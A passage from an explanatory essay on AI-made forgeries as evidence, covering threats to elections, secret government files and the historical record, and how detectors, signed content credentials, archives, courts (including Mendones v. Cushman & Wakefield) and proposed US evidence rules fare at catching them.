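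Critics have mostly objected to drawing conclusions from the 2024 elections. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argue that the data on how campaigns used AI are too incomplete to settle how much it mattered. That is fair, but missing data are not evidence of a large effect. The Munich Security Conference accepts that the impact in 2024 was negligible but expects the risk to grow as persuasive AI tools improve and people pay less attention to politics. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that the calm of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". The 2026 midterms have not confirmed these predictions.

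A better objection is that some forgers need only one reader. Simon and Altay are writing about elections, and they say that the quality of false information matters much more in other settings, such as deciding guilt in a criminal case. An intelligence analyst reads secret files as part of the job, so a forger does not have to compete with entertainment for the analyst's attention.

### Three kinds of threat

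How much AI helps therefore depends on whom the forger wants to deceive, and for how long.

| | Last-minute fake | Secret file for officials | Slow corruption of the historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Voters | A few decision-makers | Later readers, and AI systems |
| Time it must survive | Hours or days | Until the decision | Decades |
| AI's main contribution | Speed | Supporting material | Volume |
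| Main remaining limit | Reaching enough people | Getting access | Archives with good provenance |
| Who can expose it | The victim, at once | Few people outside the government | Specialists, if they look |
| Earlier example | Howard letters | Niger papers | Forged papers at Katyn |

AI lets a forger make a fake in response to that week's news and release it just before an election, when little time remains for a reply. Horvitz notes that some fabrications have to last only until they achieve a local goal, so later exposure does not matter. But the victim is usually alive, well known and able to deny the fake within the hour. The forger also has to reach many voters in that time and change their minds, and Simon and Altay's argument is most convincing on this point. Last-minute fakes get the most publicity, but they are probably not the threat that AI increases most.

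A secret file avoids both problems. The person it accuses, journalists and independent experts may never see it. If officials already favour a policy, they have a reason to accept evidence for it. A forger with access to them could supply a memo, a recording and financial records by separate routes, and the officials might take these as independent confirmation. AI makes the supporting material easy to produce but does not provide the access, so the danger comes mainly from intelligence services and well-connected middlemen who already have it. No such file made with AI is known to have influenced a major decision, but a successful one could stay secret for decades.

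The historical record may change without anyone planning it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI-made pictures and videos of past events in TikTok and Instagram search results for "history". Some looked like photographs of scenes no camera had recorded, and some distorted history. These are not forgeries if their makers present them as illustrations, but a copy can easily lose the caption that identifies it as one.

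Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) warn in *Shall androids dream of genocides?* that forgers could use AI to invent evidence about mass atrocities or alter survivors' testimony. They also note that AI systems can learn from AI-made stories, so an invention might reappear years later in a chatbot's answer with nothing to show its source.

Nobody has yet shown that AI forgeries have changed what the public believes about a major historical event. Existing archives also give older history some protection. False images online, however many, could not have altered the papers on Katyn in the Soviet party's secret file. The risk is greater for recent wars, because much of the evidence is phone videos that strangers posted online.

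## Would the old checks catch AI-made evidence?

Investigators caught older forgeries by looking for mistakes, testing paper and ink, tracing where an item came from and questioning whoever supplied it. All of these methods have modern counterparts, and those that rely on records and witnesses have held up better than those that rely on how an item looks.

### Mistakes a machine can find

An editor can use a language model to look for anachronisms as easily as a forger can, but a careful forger will already have removed whatever the model can find. The editor then has to check the document against private records that the model has not seen.

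Knowledge of events can still expose a fake that looks right. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models on a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 rejected it, noting that the sign had survived the wildfire and that the letters and flames looked odd. GPT-5.6 accepted it because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Checking against known events is less useful when a fake shows something that supposedly happened this morning, because no reliable account exists yet.

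### How well detectors work

Detectors, which look for traces of AI generation in a file, are the closest equivalent to testing paper and ink, but their results are less conclusive. The polyester in the Hitler Diaries proved the diaries were forged because manufacturers did not use it until after the war. Detectors rely on statistical patterns that differ between AI generators and may disappear when someone compresses the file.

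Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table shows the average for each type.

| Type of detector | Number tested | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built image detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% |
| Language models specialised in forensics | 6 | 39% | 18% |
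| General-purpose AI models | 8 | 52% | 6% |

The best performer overall, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake. Gemini would flag 60 fakes and about 14 genuine pictures, so about four in five of its warnings would be right. The average purpose-built detector would flag 28 fakes and 104 genuine pictures, so only about one in five of its warnings would be right.

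Even these figures may be too favourable. Yu and colleagues could include a fake only if someone had documented how it was made or altered, so their collection leaves out fakes that nobody has traced. But fact-checkers also have little reason to write about fakes too crude to fool anyone, and a shortage of those in the collection would make the figures less favourable.

Detectors do much better on the collections researchers normally use to test them than on other material. A detector trained by Yu and colleagues averaged 95% on eight other collections but 61% on theirs, where guessing would score 50%. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, an earlier test on material from the internet, found accuracy well below what vendors advertised, according to *VendorBench-100* (2026). In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer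 than half of the detectors scored above 60% on a measure where guessing also scores 50%. Political fakes may be especially hard to detect. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) notes that they often show several people or mix real and artificial elements, while many detectors work best on simpler material.

A detector can catch more fakes if its operator accepts more false alarms. Of the 12 detectors tested in *LAION-Mobile* (2026), only five did better than chance on modern AI images. With their cut-offs set for those images, these five flagged between 39% and 63% of genuine smartphone photographs as AI-made. Someone incriminated by a genuine photograph could then cite a detector to support a false denial.

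Small edits are also a problem. A Chinese newspaper reported that someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Most of the picture was real, as was most of the sales letter that forgers readdressed to a South African commander. Yu and colleagues found that most detectors missed such edits.

The general-purpose models succeeded partly by using the surrounding post. For 126 images that had circulated with text or other material around them, GPT-5.6 caught 62% when given the whole post but 34% when given the picture alone. A caption or visible watermark may have revealed the fake, and a forger can crop those out.

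An unnamed social media platform already uses a detector that was 86% accurate on a public collection of realistic AI images, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026). The platform ran it on posts with more than 500 views and reduced the visibility of some accounts that posted a lot of AI material. The researchers measured the result mainly by whether people used the platform more, which doesn't show how many political forgeries the system stopped.

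All of these figures are for still images and do not carry over to cloned voices on a telephone line or long videos, which courts also need tools to check. In Canada, Maura Grossman co-directs a team building a free tool in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-made. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that she has tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

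Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told American rule-makers in October 2026 that she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that this is a prediction, not a proof. Anderson also works with the coalition behind the main alternative to detection, a system of signed labels.

### What a signed label proves

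The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for these labels, called Content Credentials, which record an item's provenance in a form that software can check.

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of what it did, for example that it took a photograph at a certain time or generated an image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel would produce a different code.
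3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to a company, publisher or device.
4. The viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the file or the record since the signing, the check fails.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record and link it to the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

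A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was honest or that the scene was real. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of an actor, or of a fake image on a screen. If an intelligence service had signed its copy of the Zinoviev letter, readers would have known that the copy came from the service, but not who wrote the letter.

A missing signature proves even less, because most genuine photographs and documents have none. A screenshot creates a new file without the signed record, and platforms may discard the record when they compress an upload. A forger can also remove the record deliberately, as Soviet forgers sent photocopies to hide the original paper.

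Companies can hide a watermark in the image itself, and the watermark may survive some of this handling. But Anderson told the rule-makers that each company runs its own system, so there is no universal way to check content. Anderson also said that watermarks will improve but won't become completely reliable. A forger who runs a freely available model can avoid adding a watermark.

Credentials are therefore more useful for defending genuine evidence than for catching forgeries. A news agency that signs its photographs gives a suspicious reader something to check, and a politician who calls one of them fake has to explain the signature. A leaked memo is harder to defend this way, because the leaker may need to remove its history for their own safety.

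### Archives and logs

An archive can protect a document without special technology by keeping a reliably dated copy. An editor can compare a suspicious version with that copy to see what has changed. The copy also shows that the text existed by that date, so nobody could have written it later to fit events. A library or website can give a digital file similar protection by publishing its hash, which doesn't reveal the contents.

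A dated document can still be false, and a forger can plant it in an archive. Soviet officers put forged papers in the graves at Katyn so that investigators would find them. The historian Abe Gibson, writing for the American Historical Association (2021), argues that historians may have to vouch for physical archives and separate genuine artefacts from fakes. To do that, they need records of who deposited each item and who has handled it since.

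AI companies' logs could partly replace the confessions that investigators lose when forgers need fewer accomplices. A log might show which account was used to request a forged letter, and on what day, which is more exact than a defector's memory. But the company has to keep the logs and be willing or obliged to share them, and it has none for a model that forgers run on their own computers. Investigators usually also need a suspect or an account before they know which logs to request, so this evidence tends to arrive late.

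Brinsa worries that proof will depend on who holds a file's history. A large company can produce upload records and access logs, while a private citizen with equally genuine evidence may have only a copy that a friend forwarded.

### A fake witness in California

A court can demand originals and question the person who supplied them, as Parnell's lawyer questioned Pigott. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs had no lawyer and asked the court to rule for them without a trial. Some of the videos they submitted in support seemed to show witnesses speaking.

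Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious of two video exhibits. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the speaker in them was monotone and did not pause where people normally would. The judge could compare them with another exhibit that appeared to show the same woman in real life. Extracts from the ruling published by EDRM, an organisation concerned with digital evidence, also describe missing facial expressions and looping footage. At a hearing in June 2025, one of the plaintiffs said that some of the people in the videos were dead or that she could not reach them.

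The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the videos. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her on an anachronism in their account of the phone they had used, which did not fit the history of Apple Intelligence. Apple introduced this set of AI features only with iOS 18, and it required an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. In September she dismissed their lawsuit as a penalty for submitting fabricated evidence, and in November she refused to reconsider, as TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports.

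The videos were poor, so the case does not show that judges can recognise good deepfakes by watching them. But the problems with the phone and the missing witnesses would have counted against a flawless video too.

### The proposed American rules

US federal courts normally let a jury see an item if there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine (Rule 901). For a recording, a witness who identifies the voice is usually enough, even if the judge thinks the recording is probably fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, has drafted Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes.

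Under the draft, a party who claims AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. An ordinary witness will usually not be enough for this, since a good fake can fool someone who knows the speaker.

The first requirement is meant to ensure that a party can't make the other side pay to prove a video is real merely by calling it a deepfake. The committee acknowledges that the draft does not directly address the liar's dividend, which it describes as a risk that jurors will trust no evidence at all. But it notes that judges already have some power over baseless claims. In 2021 a federal court in New York threw out a judgment won by a defendant whose lawyer had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The first requirement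 could still be hard on a poor defendant who knows that a recording is fake but has no expert and no access to the original file.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Most of the others concern its history, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file or a gap in the record of who held it.

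Rule 707 would instead cover evidence that everyone agrees an AI system produced, such as a program's opinion on whether two artworks are similar, when no expert presents it. The side offering the evidence would have to show that the method was reliable and suited to the case. A deepfake detector's result would probably fall under this rule if nobody testified about how the detector worked, and the error rates above suggest that many detectors would be hard to prove reliable enough.

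Neither rule is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but decided in May 2026 not to advance it and prepared a revised version for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect. The committee is holding Rule 901(c) in reserve and has not formally proposed it. It discussed deepfakes with experts in October 2026, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the AI project.

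The case for waiting is that judges have seen few deepfake disputes. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The Justice Department also opposed Rule 707 as premature, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). But a nurse named Melissa Sims told the committee that she had been arrested because of deepfake evidence and that the harm was already happening.

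The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. One judge who responded described a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without publicly explaining why, and the fabrication was disclosed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. Rule 901(c) would probably not have prevented the indictment, because defence lawyers do not take part when a grand jury decides whether to bring charges.

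Canada has relied on its existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that judges should not accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. In a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

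### Public bodies in France and the United States

VIGINUM, the French agency that studied Storm-1516, now does work like that of the American Active Measures Working Group. It belongs to the office that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister, and it publishes technical reports that journalists and other governments can examine. Its report on Storm-1516 can help an editor recognise the operation's next story, but it came too late for people who had already seen the earlier ones.

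The United States cut back this work in 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that office had helped to censor Americans. His objection is stronger when an office presses platforms to remove posts than when it publishes evidence that a foreign letter is forged, because readers remain free to disagree with the evidence.

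American universities, journalists and AI companies still expose forgeries, but they cannot read intercepted messages or ask an embassy for its original files. Nobody knows how many forgeries the closed offices would have caught, so the effect of closing them is unclear. International bodies may fill part of the gap. *A Week in Operations* (Cristo, 2026) reports that the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism formally identified a Pravda network operation about a Russian missile incident over Poland.

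### Which checks work before a decision

| Check | Record before a decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the supposed author | Worked for the Howard letters | People may not believe the denial |
| Comparison with genuine records | Worked for the Niger papers, in about a month | Someone must hold the records and share them |
| Questioning the supplier in court | Worked in *Mendones* | Takes months, and fails if nobody asks |
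| AI detectors | Fast, but miss many fakes | Too unreliable to decide a case alone |
| Content credentials | Fast if present, but unproven against political forgeries | Most files have none |
| Public bodies | Stopped some Soviet forgeries early | Detailed reports usually come later |
| Company logs and confessions | Mostly correct the record later | Investigators need a suspect or an account |
| Archives | Fast if a matching copy exists, otherwise later | No copy exists of an invented document |

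The checks with the best record need somebody who has independent information and enough time to use it. Judge Kolakowski could wait three months for answers before ruling, but a country cannot postpone an election because a recording has appeared. An editor can at least hold a story for a few hours and call the person accused in it. That takes little effort and would have helped Ralph Willis more than any detector.
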